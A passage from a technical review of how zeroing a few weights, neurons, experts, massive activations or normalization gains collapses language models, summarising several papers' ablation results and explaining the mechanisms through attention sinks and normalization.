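| Model | Weights zeroed | Chosen by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Published coordinates | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Published coordinates | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
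| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Published coordinates | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Published coordinates | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Published coordinates | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Magnitude | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Magnitude | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
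| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Magnitude | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 | Magnitude | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five results confirm that a few weights can ruin a model, but it is somewhat unclear where the paper got the weights' positions. Its methods section says the OLMo positions came from a ranking by magnitude, while its results section credits Yu and colleagues. Llama-3-8B isn't in the directory above. For OLMo-7B, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed only two of the four listed weights. All four write to the same coordinate, so the other two may have kept part of the massive activation going, which might be why the model still answered many multiple-choice questions correctly. Zeroing all four would test this.

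The other five results don't show that newer models have no super weights. According to the paper's abstract, the damage from pruning super weights doesn't occur in all language models, but the weights were chosen differently in the two groups of models. In the invented example above, the weight of 3 was larger than the weight of 2 but had almost no effect, because it multiplied a small number. The same could be true of the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a large magnitude isn't enough to identify a super weight.

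To show that these five models have no super weights, one would have to run the search for spikes on each, zero every candidate and find no damage. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed ten weights in total, out of tens of billions, and chose them without using the activations.

### Zeroing activations in 21 models

Setting certain activations to zero makes Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapse. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters and found a small set of critical neurons in every one. They use "neuron" to mean any single activation, identified by its layer and index, although the word usually refers to an intermediate number in a feed-forward block. Masking a neuron means setting that activation to zero. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of down projections.

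Masking one neuron can remove the effect of many weights. Setting coordinate k of a down projection's output to zero at every token is equivalent to setting all of row k to zero, which is 8,192 weights in a matrix with 8,192 columns. The "three neurons out of 1.1 billion" that Qin and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-72B are therefore not directly comparable with the single weight in Llama-7B. One weight may still dominate the row, as it does in Llama-7B, but the masking experiments can't show whether it does.

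The method finds the neurons in two stages. It first adds random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token Wikipedia text, runs the model 100 times with different noise, and ranks all the activations by how far they move on average from their values without noise. It then masks the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until the model's perplexity on the text is at least ten times its original value.

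Qin and colleagues call the second stage greedy, but it follows the ranking from the first stage instead of choosing the most harmful neuron at each step. The set it returns could include neurons that do nothing, so the reported number is an upper limit on how many are needed.

The number of neurons that had to be masked to raise perplexity tenfold ranged from 3 to 45 and didn't follow model size. Three were enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, while Qwen2.5-32B needed 45. The damage varied even more. With three neurons masked, Gemma-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. Spreading probability evenly over the vocabulary would give a far lower perplexity, so the model must have been confidently wrong about most tokens. With 45 masked, Qwen2.5-32B's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 101, only slightly over the tenfold threshold. When Qin and colleagues raised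 the threshold to a hundredfold, masking 1,000 neurons in that model wasn't enough to reach it.

Masking 11 neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised its perplexity from 12.4 to 401. Masking four neurons in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B raised their perplexities to about 1.6 million and 380,000. Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing the two largest down-projection weights in these models, or close relatives of them, did not reduce performance. The models are clearly not robust, but it is still unknown whether removing any single weight could ruin them.

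The critical neurons seem to be a stable property of each model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 reasoning model, 16 texts of several kinds in five languages all led to the same three neurons. Very short texts gave unstable results, but in Llama-3.3-70B the result stabilized at seven neurons once the text had about ten tokens. Removing those seven neurons also ruined the earlier Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B, and removing the three found in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ruined the version without instruction training. Instruction training evidently doesn't change which neurons are critical, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found for super weights.

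Masking also reduced three models of about 70 billion parameters to a score of zero on seven benchmarks. These scores mostly confirm that the models could no longer write usable text. For example, the multiple-choice scoring on one benchmark accepted an answer only if the model wrote a sentence in a fixed format, so a damaged model that still ranked the correct option first but could not write that sentence would also have scored zero. The coding benchmark measured whether the output contained any code, without running it.

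### Why the collapse is abrupt

Qin and colleagues masked the three neurons in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B one after another and asked the model for the capital of France. With one neuron masked, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74. With two masked, the probability was 0.46 and "Paris" was still the top prediction. With all three masked, it was 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher. Masking the second neuron lowered the log-probability of "Paris" by about 0.5 nats, and masking the third lowered it by about 11.4. The sudden drop appears in the probabilities themselves, so it isn't an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

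Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The undamaged model's perplexity was 17.9. It was at most 18.5 with any one neuron masked, 19.7 with any two and 24.9 with any three, but 1,585,571 with all four. Each of the four can therefore prevent the collapse on its own, so the last neuron masked before a collapse isn't necessarily more important than the others.

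The formula for small updates can't describe this collapse. It has one term for each change and one for each pair of changes, and the measurements for single neurons and pairs are enough to fit them all. Adding up the terms for all four neurons predicts a perplexity of about 23, but the real figure is about 70,000 times higher. The collapse depends on an interaction that appears only when all four neurons are removed. Testing components one or two at a time can therefore miss a small set that would ruin the model.

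Qin and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit in which the remaining neurons partly compensate for the missing ones. The coordinates from Yu and colleagues suggest a simple way this could happen, because several super weights in one model often write to the same coordinate. If later layers need the value there to be large but not exact, any one of these weights might be enough.

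An experiment with partial masking supports the idea that the critical activations need only be roughly the right size. Qin and colleagues multiplied the seven critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors. The undamaged model's perplexity was 5.54. It was 5.52 at a factor of 0.8 and 6.09 at 0.5, so halving the activations did little damage. At 0.3 it was 2,194, and at zero it was 3.9 million. Reversing the signs while keeping the sizes raised perplexity only to 25.8. Changing an activation's sign doesn't alter the vector length that normalization divides by, so these results fit the idea that the later layers depend on that length.

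The flat region near the original values also explains why some searches fail. Qin and colleagues compared their ranking of neurons with two others, one by the size of the activations and one by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change to an activation would affect perplexity. Masking up to 1,000 neurons from the top of either list raised the perplexity of the three largest models only modestly. The gradient is measured at the original values, where it is almost zero, even though perplexity rises sharply at about a third of the original size.

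The critical neurons are concentrated in the down projections, but other parts of a feed-forward block can also fail badly if many more neurons are masked. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, masking the 1,000 highest-ranked outputs of the up and gate projections raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498. Qin and colleagues describe this kind of damage as mild, but the 37-fold increase is well over their own threshold for collapse. Masking 1,000 attention neurons in the same model raised perplexity only to 14.8.

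The collapse also doesn't seem to come from rounding. Qin and colleagues repeated the masking in three small models with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and got almost identical perplexities at all three precisions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts are critical to a mixture-of-experts model, even though each expert sees only some of the tokens. They looked for experts whose down projections produce extreme outputs. They counted an expert as a super expert if its largest output was in the top 0.5% of all experts and more than a tenth of the largest output anywhere in the model, and if the expert was in one of the layers where massive activations form.

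Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 6,144 experts, has three super experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the largest from any other expert was 63.5. Pruning all three raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 8.70 to 59.86, and the model's text became repetitive and uninformative. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. When Su and colleagues pruned randomly chosen experts instead, perplexity was 8.71 and average accuracy didn't fall.

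Mixtral-8x7B has only one super expert among its 256 experts, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two among 1,782. Pruning them raised perplexity by 62% in Mixtral and 70% in DeepSeek, and reduced both models' GSM8K scores by more than half. Su and colleagues found the same super experts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model.

Perplexity can greatly understate the damage from pruning, as it did for DeepSeek-R1. Pruning ten super experts, out of the model's 15,677 experts, raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, or 0.44 nats per token. But the model's average score on five difficult benchmarks fell from 75.6% to 1.8%, and its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 79.3% to zero. These tasks require a long chain of reasoning, in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the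 pruned model scored 5.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to produce any valid answer.

A super expert is much larger than a super weight. Wesel estimates that the three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B hold about 0.046% of the model's weights, or roughly 14 million. To find out whether single weights inside them were responsible, he ran an unreviewed test for the company Ceramic. He applied the search by Yu and colleagues to every expert in several open mixture-of-experts models, looking for layers where an activation above 50 both entered and left the down projection.

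All the models had candidate weights, but only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Its three super weights were in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. When asked what to order at a noodle restaurant, the damaged model wrote "Oh Oh" followed by rows of asterisks. Even this output required unusually random sampling, because at normal settings the model often ended its message immediately.

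The damaged Qwen3 still scored better than chance on a sample of 570 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Wesel attributes this to his scoring method, which compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The correct letter could therefore still rank first, as the correct option often did for OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy.

Wesel suggests that Qwen3 is the exception because of how Alibaba trained its router. Training usually includes a penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. In the other models he tested, the penalty was computed separately for each small batch of text, but Alibaba computed it over a much larger batch for Qwen3. This lets Qwen3's experts specialize more, and a specialized expert might be harder to replace. Testing the idea would require training large models with both versions of the penalty, which he didn't do.

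It is also possible that the other models depend on something the search can't find. After Wesel zeroed the candidates, the models' activation spikes remained, but only on one side of the down projection, so they could no longer be traced to a particular weight. An extreme output with no extreme input could be the sum of many moderate products. Zeroing any one of the weights involved would then do little, but pruning the whole expert would still remove the output, as it did in the models Su and colleagues tested.

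## How one outlier activation reaches every later layer

Zeroing a super weight does part of its damage by removing a massive activation, a single number at one coordinate of one token. Removing that number affects the whole text because normalization changes the token's other coordinates in response, and attention then passes the change on to other tokens.

### Where massive activations appear

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. The residual stream at one layer of Llama-2-7B holds about 40,000 activations for a short text, and at most four of them are massive. In one example the four were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2. They always appear at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.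 In Llama-2-13B they appear at coordinates 2100 and 4743, only on the first token. In Mixtral-8x7B they appear at coordinates 2070 and 3398, also on words with little meaning such as "and" and "of", and the largest reached 7,100.

Some of these coordinates match the rows of the super weights that Yu and colleagues listed. The super weight of Llama-2-7B is in row 2533 of a down projection, so it writes to coordinate 2533. Llama-2-13B's is in row 4743, and the one in Mistral-7B, a smaller relative of Mixtral, is in row 2070. The depths match too. Yu and colleagues place Llama-2-7B's super weight in layer 1, counting from zero, and Sun, Chen and colleagues first see the massive activations in the output of layer 2, counting from one.

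### Setting them to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested what the massive activations do by running each model up to the layer where the activations first appear, setting them to zero once, and letting the later layers run as usual. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Llama-2-13B's perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

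When the test was repeated with each activation set to its average over 100 texts instead of zero, Llama-2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 and its accuracy was 68.94%.

Replacing these activations with the same number in every text didn't hurt the predictions, so later layers don't use them for information about the text, such as its topic. Setting them to zero did hurt the predictions, which shows that their size matters a great deal. The activations therefore work like a learned bias, a constant that later layers depend on. Unlike a bias, this constant isn't stored in the model. An early block has to produce it again for every text, so changing one weight in that block can remove it.

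The activations are also nearly constant without any intervention. Over 100 texts, the largest in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the size of the average. The activations' positions vary more, because the first full stop can come anywhere in a text. The test with averages changed only the values, so it doesn't show that the positions are unimportant.

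### How a feed-forward block writes the spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced these activations, which they call spikes, through seven Llama and Qwen models. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, which gives Llama-2-7B 64 blocks. Block 4, the feed-forward block of the second layer, adds the spike to the residual stream. The next 57 blocks typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the spike stays almost unchanged until block 62 cancels it by adding a number of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama-2-13B, block 8 adds the spike, and blocks 78 and 79 of 80 cancel it. Without this cancellation, the final normalization would turn every token with a spike into almost the same vector, and the model would predict much the same next token after each of them.

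The block can produce such a large number because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. Let h be the normalized vector that enters the block, and let g(i) and u(i) be row i of the gate and up projections. Intermediate number i is SiLU(g(i)·h) × (u(i)·h), where a dot between two vectors means their dot product. SiLU is the block's non-linear function, x / (1 + e^−x). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so SiLU(5) is 4.97 and SiLU(−5) is −0.03. For tokens that get a spike, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU changes its inputs very little. Leaving it out, the block adds this to coordinate k:

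y(k) ≈ W(k,1) (g(1)·h) (u(1)·h) + W(k,2) (g(2)·h) (u(2)·h) + …

At the spike coordinates, some entries W(k,i) of the down projection are unusually large, and the matching rows g(i) and u(i) point in nearly the same direction. Let s be a vector of length 1 in that direction, so that g(i) = a s and u(i) = b s for some numbers a and b. If this one column dominates the sum, then

y(k) ≈ W(k,i) × a × b × (s·h)² = λ (s·h)²

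where λ stands for the product of the three fixed numbers. One of them is W(k,i), so setting that weight to zero removes the whole term. Sun, Canziani and colleagues reach the same result without assuming a single column. They write the full sum as a matrix multiplied by h on both sides, and find that for the spike coordinates of Llama-2-7B one eigenvalue of the matrix is far larger than the rest. This eigenvalue is λ.

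Their last step contains a slip. Normalization gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of coordinates, so s·h equals √d times the cosine of the angle between s and h. Squaring this gives

y(k) ≈ λ d cos²

The paper prints this as λ √d cos instead of λ d cos². For d = 4,096 and a cosine of 0.5, the printed formula gives 32 λ, but the correct result is 1,024 λ. The error doesn't affect the paper's measurements, which come from the models themselves, but the correct formula explains the size of the spikes much better. For a vector in a random direction, cos² is on average 1/d, so an ordinary token gets only about λ. If λ were 2, an invented value, an ordinary token would get about 2 and a token with a cosine of 0.5 would get 2,048, which is roughly the size of the largest spikes in Llama-2-7B.

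The spike coordinates of a model all have nearly the same s, so they grow together in fixed proportions. In the Llama-2-7B example above, the two larger activations presumably belong to one token and the two smaller ones to the other. The ratio within each pair is nearly the same (2,622 / 1,547 = 1.69 and 802 / 477 = 1.68), although the activations in the first pair are more than three times as large as those in the second.

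A token gets a spike if the early layers turn its vector towards s. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention goes to itself, and each attention block applies the same matrix to its normalized vector in every text. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when they come first, but they rarely do so elsewhere. Most of the other 113 are rare characters whose embeddings have hardly moved from their random starting values. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they go through much the same process as a first token.

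Papers disagree on some of the details. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the learned gains before the feed-forward block also enlarge the first token's vector in the layer where the spike forms. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls the spike, which appears once that coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. It also finds that a premise of an earlier explanation from 2026 holds for only a few models. A single controlling coordinate would be compatible with the formula above only if s points mostly along that coordinate.

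### How normalization spreads the change

Suppose a token's stream vector has one coordinate of 1,000 and 4,095 coordinates of size 1. Its length is the square root of 1,000,000 + 4,095, or about 1,002. RMSNorm therefore multiplies every coordinate by √4,096 / 1,002, or about 0.064. The large coordinate becomes about 63.9 and the others about 0.064.

If the large coordinate is set to zero, the length falls to about 64 and normalization leaves the other coordinates at about 1, which is about 16 times larger than before, although nothing was written to them. Each later block normalizes the stream again, so the same happens in every block until the one where the spike would have been cancelled. In Llama-2-7B, losing the spike therefore changes nearly every number that the next 57 blocks read from that token.

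Halving the large coordinate has a much smaller effect. The vector's length becomes about 504, so after normalization the large coordinate is 63.5 and the others are 0.127. The normalized vector still points in almost the same direction as before. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that halving the critical activations in Llama-3.3-70B did little damage, and it also explains why a natural variation of 5.5% is harmless.

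Normalization also makes large and small spikes nearly equal. In Llama-2-7B, the token with values of 2,622 and 1,547 ends up with coordinates of about 55.1 and 32.5, and the token with 802 and 477 ends up with 55.0 and 32.7, ignoring signs. On the first token, an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004. The later blocks therefore receive nearly the same vector for both tokens, with little information about which words they were.

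### How the constant vector attracts attention

The key of a token with a spike is the product of the key matrix and the token's normalized vector. Only two coordinates of that vector are large, so the key is essentially a fixed mixture of two columns of the matrix. This key is almost the same for every text, so an attention head can learn queries that match it. In heads that do, the token becomes an attention sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, from layer 3 onwards, the average attention scores between ordinary tokens were mostly negative, while those for the tokens with spikes were slightly positive. After the softmax, the tokens with spikes therefore receive most of the attention.

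Suppose a token can attend to 20 ordinary tokens with scores of −3 and one sink with a score of 1. The sink gets 73% of the attention, and the ordinary tokens share the remaining 27%. If the sink loses its spike and its score falls to −3, it gets 5%, and the ordinary tokens' share rises to 95%.

A head's contribution to the stream depends on the value vectors as well as the attention shares. Sinks usually have very small value vectors, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds very little. In the example, removing the spike more than triples what the head takes from the other tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found that the sinks' small contribution is nearly identical for every token that attends to them, so it acts like an added constant. When a spike disappears, this constant is lost too, and the heads in every later layer mix far more of the other tokens into each token than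 they did in training. The error therefore reaches tokens that never had a spike.

### Models that survive without their massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested zeroing massive activations in two Llama models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on many more models, including some without gated feed-forward blocks. It measured perplexity on WikiText, with a beginning-of-sequence token at the start of each text, as most of these models expect.

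| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B (0724) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
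| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing the massive activations with their averages barely changed any model's perplexity on WikiText, so these activations are close to constant in all of these models, though only some models depend on the constant. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations, possibly because it normalizes each block's output.

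The two Llama-3.2 models collapsed, but Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two large weights in models of the same names without harming them. Those two weights were therefore probably not the ones that produce the massive activations.

Owen and colleagues could not find a clear sign that separates the models that collapse when their massive activations are zeroed from those that don't. In most of the models that collapse, these activations rise abruptly in the first few layers, stay level and then fall abruptly. In Falcon-2-11B, which zeroing hardly affects, they rise in several steps. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its largest activations come in the last layer and it still has the worst collapse in the table. The effect also varies within a model family. Zeroing raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity about thirteenfold but Gemma-2-9B's by only 11%.

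The result also depends on whether the input begins with the start marker. Without it, Gemma-7B and both Gemma-2 models have no massive activations to remove, and they predict text less well. Qin and colleagues ranked activations by sensitivity and found a critical set in every model they tested, possibly because models also depend on activations too small to count as massive. Almost all of this work concerns models with ordinary attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied massive activations in models that combine it with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation.

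### Whether spikes and sinks need each other

Shi and colleagues regard sinks as a consequence of spikes. In Qwen3-4B, the spike forms in layer 7 and sinks appear in the next layer. When they masked the coordinates entering attention that had large learned gains, the sinks weakened and the model's MMLU score rose from 53.8% to 54.3%.

Retraining experiments suggest a looser connection. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens of text, and changed one part of the recipe at a time. They recorded the largest activation and the share of attention heads with a sink.

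| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalization with a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Add a learned gate to each head that depends on the current text | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Train only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
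| Train without weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Train on twice as much text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The second and third models developed sinks without large spikes. In the model trained only on long contexts, the spike was ten times larger than usual, but few heads had a sink. Sinks and large spikes can therefore exist largely without each other, with perplexity about the same.

The model with gates had hardly any sinks or spikes. A gate lets a head reduce its own output, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks normally serve this purpose. In their view, a head whose information isn't useful for the current token can send its attention to the sink. They also found that the heads with sinks mostly attend to nearby tokens, which fits the drop in sinks when they trained models only on long contexts.

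These results describe how models develop, not what happens when the spikes are removed from a finished model. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a removal test on GPT-2, a Pythia model and Llama-3-8B, which held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median in every layer. The sinks depended on these coordinates in Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, but not in the other two models, which use LayerNorm. Prediction error rose in all three models. The test used only eight texts, and because it fixed only three coordinates, it can't rule out a role for others.

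The retraining experiments and the tests on finished models are compatible because a design can work without large spikes even if a given trained model depends on them. A model that has never had large spikes can learn another way to form sinks, as the second and third models in the table did. In a finished Llama model, training has fitted the key matrices and queries to one particular vector, and the model has no substitute when that vector changes.

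### Why training produces them

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that attention needs a constant, and that a model without one learns to build it during training. To test this, they trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each head to supply this constant. The model performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations.

Owen and colleagues got the same reduction in GPT-2, though their version scored worse on HellaSwag. But in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the extra key and value didn't help. The largest activation was 1,512 with them and 1,416 without. Attention went to the extra key in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the first token. The need for a constant may partly explain the spikes, but supplying one doesn't prevent them in every design.

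Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the cause in how training computes its updates. Training works backwards through the model to compute gradients, which measure how the error depends on each number. Attention passes gradients back in the same proportions it used to pass values forward. If a later token gave the first token half its attention in one head, the first token's value receives half of the gradient at that head's output for the later token. If 500 later tokens did this and their gradients were all the same, the first token's value would receive 250 times the gradient at a single token's output.

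Normalization weakens this gradient as it passes back, in proportion to the size of the vector being normalized. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) have the same normalized form, but adding 0.1 to a coordinate of the second vector changes that form only about a tenth as much as adding it to the first, and the gradient is a tenth as large. A token with a spike therefore sends back much less of the accumulated gradient than it would otherwise. Chen, Lin and Yao argue that spikes grow for this reason. In the models they measured, the gradient at the first token, before normalization weakened it, was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

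They tested the idea by changing how gradients pass through the values, so that tokens with small value vectors, as sinks usually have, get much less gradient. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, this reduced the typical gradient at the first token from 40 times the average of its neighbours to about 6 times. The spikes became much smaller, but the sinks remained. Because the change also altered the values themselves, they trained a second version that kept the standard forward calculation and changed only the gradients. Its spikes shrank similarly, which can't be explained only by what spikes do when the model runs. They tried the change only on Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters.

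A need to weaken gradients explains why spikes grow. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) attribute the limit on that growth to weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They trained a model with 51 million parameters until its activations were near their peak, then continued with and without weight decay. The typical size of an activation kept rising without weight decay but fell by 11% with it, even at a constant learning rate. In runs with different amounts of weight decay, the peak size of the largest activation was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the amount, so four times as much decay would roughly halve the peak.

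The 7-billion-parameter models fit this account fairly well. Without weight decay, the largest activation was about three times its usual size. When training lasted twice as long, it was about half its usual size, as expected if spikes grow and later shrink.

AdamW, a variant of Adam, also seems to be involved. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so even a very small gradient can move a weight a long way if it keeps the same sign. McClendon and colleagues measured the gradients on the weights that write the largest coordinates in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The gradients pushed these weights up, but they were far too weak to outweigh weight decay until AdamW's division enlarged them.

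Chance mostly determines which coordinates carry spikes. Three versions of this Pythia model differ only in their random starting point, and no two share any of their three largest coordinates on the sink token. In the default version these are 357, 130 and 966, and in another they are 110, 345 and 27. The coordinates were settled after about 4,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A list of super weights from one trained model would therefore probably be wrong for a second model trained with the same recipe.

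McClendon and colleagues found that the top three coordinates can partly replace one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of them reduced attention to the sink by 0.004 to 0.015, but removing all three reduced it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Qin and colleagues found a more extreme case in Llama-3.2-1B, where any one of four critical activations was enough to prevent a collapse. By the end of training, the top three coordinates in the Pythia model accounted for 99% of the squared length of the sink's vector, up from 55% at step 16,000. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates survive and others collapse.

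One result seems to conflict with the gradient explanation, which predicts that when fewer heads have a sink, less gradient builds up on the first token and its spike is smaller. In the model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained only on long contexts, few heads had a sink, but the spike was ten times larger. The explanation could still be right, because the share of heads with a sink doesn't measure the total attention that a token receives. When thousands of later tokens each give the first token a small share, the total can be large. Measuring the gradients in that model would help to test the explanation.

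## Normalization gains and biases

Massive activations affect a model through the division in each normalization layer. The layer's gains and biases are also sensitive, because changing one of them alters one coordinate of the layer's output at every token of every text.

### Three formulas

Write x(k) for coordinate k of the vector that enters the layer, and γ(k) and β(k) for its gain and bias.

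LayerNorm: y(k) = γ(k) · (x(k) − μ) / σ + β(k)

RMSNorm: y(k) = γ(k) · x(k) / r

BatchNorm: y(k) = γ(k) · (x(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k) + β(k)

In LayerNorm, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a single token's coordinates. In RMSNorm, r is the square root of the mean of their squares. BatchNorm, which is common in image classifiers, takes the mean and standard deviation of a single coordinate over a whole batch of inputs. A network with BatchNorm usually stores running averages of both during training and uses them afterwards, so that its output for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

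*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) lists eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Five use RMSNorm without a bias, and three use LayerNorm with a bias.

Normalization gains and biases are a tiny share of a model's parameters. Llama-2-13B has one normalization before each of its 80 blocks and one at the end, each with 5,120 gains, one per coordinate. That makes 81 × 5,120 = 414,720 gains, or about 0.003% of its parameters. BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter version of BERT, has 25 LayerNorms with 768 gains and 768 biases each, for a total of 38,400, or 0.035% of its parameters.

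### What one gain changes

Raising a gain from 0.1 to 1 makes one coordinate of the layer's output ten times larger for any text. But a weight in a down projection has a large effect only on tokens where the intermediate activation it multiplies is large.

In a pre-norm model, the attention block multiplies the normalized vector by the query, key and value matrices, so multiplying gain k by ten has exactly the same effect as multiplying column k of all three matrices by ten. In Llama-2-13B each of these columns has 5,120 entries, so changing one gain is equivalent to changing 15,360 weights. The gain doesn't scale coordinate k of the residual stream, so the change affects later blocks only through the output this block adds to the stream.

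In a post-norm model, the gain multiplies the stream, so changes in successive layers compound. Halving the gain at coordinate k in 12 successive normalizations shrinks whatever the first block wrote to that coordinate by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096, if the rest of the vector keeps its size. In a pre-norm model, each of those changes only halves the coordinate in one block's input. Setting a gain and its bias to zero in a post-norm model erases everything written to that coordinate of the stream so far, while in a pre-norm model it only removes the coordinate from one block's input.

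### Zeroing 48 numbers in BERT

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) were the first to show, in *BERT Busters*, how much damage changing a few gains and biases can do. BERT is a post-norm model that reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. Each of its layers ends with a LayerNorm on the stream, called the output LayerNorm. They looked for coordinates whose gain and bias in the output LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average, in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two such coordinates, 308 and 381. They loosened the criterion slightly for BERT-large and RoBERTa.

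They then set the gain and the bias at these coordinates to zero in every layer. BERT-base has 2 such coordinates and 12 layers, so this changes 48 of its 110 million parameters. They hid 15% of the tokens in WikiText passages and measured the average loss on the hidden tokens, in nats. As a control, they zeroed the same number of gains and biases at randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

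| Model | Numbers zeroed | Loss, undamaged | Loss, random coordinates | Loss, outlier coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| RoBERTa | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
| Multilingual BERT | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| BERT-large | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

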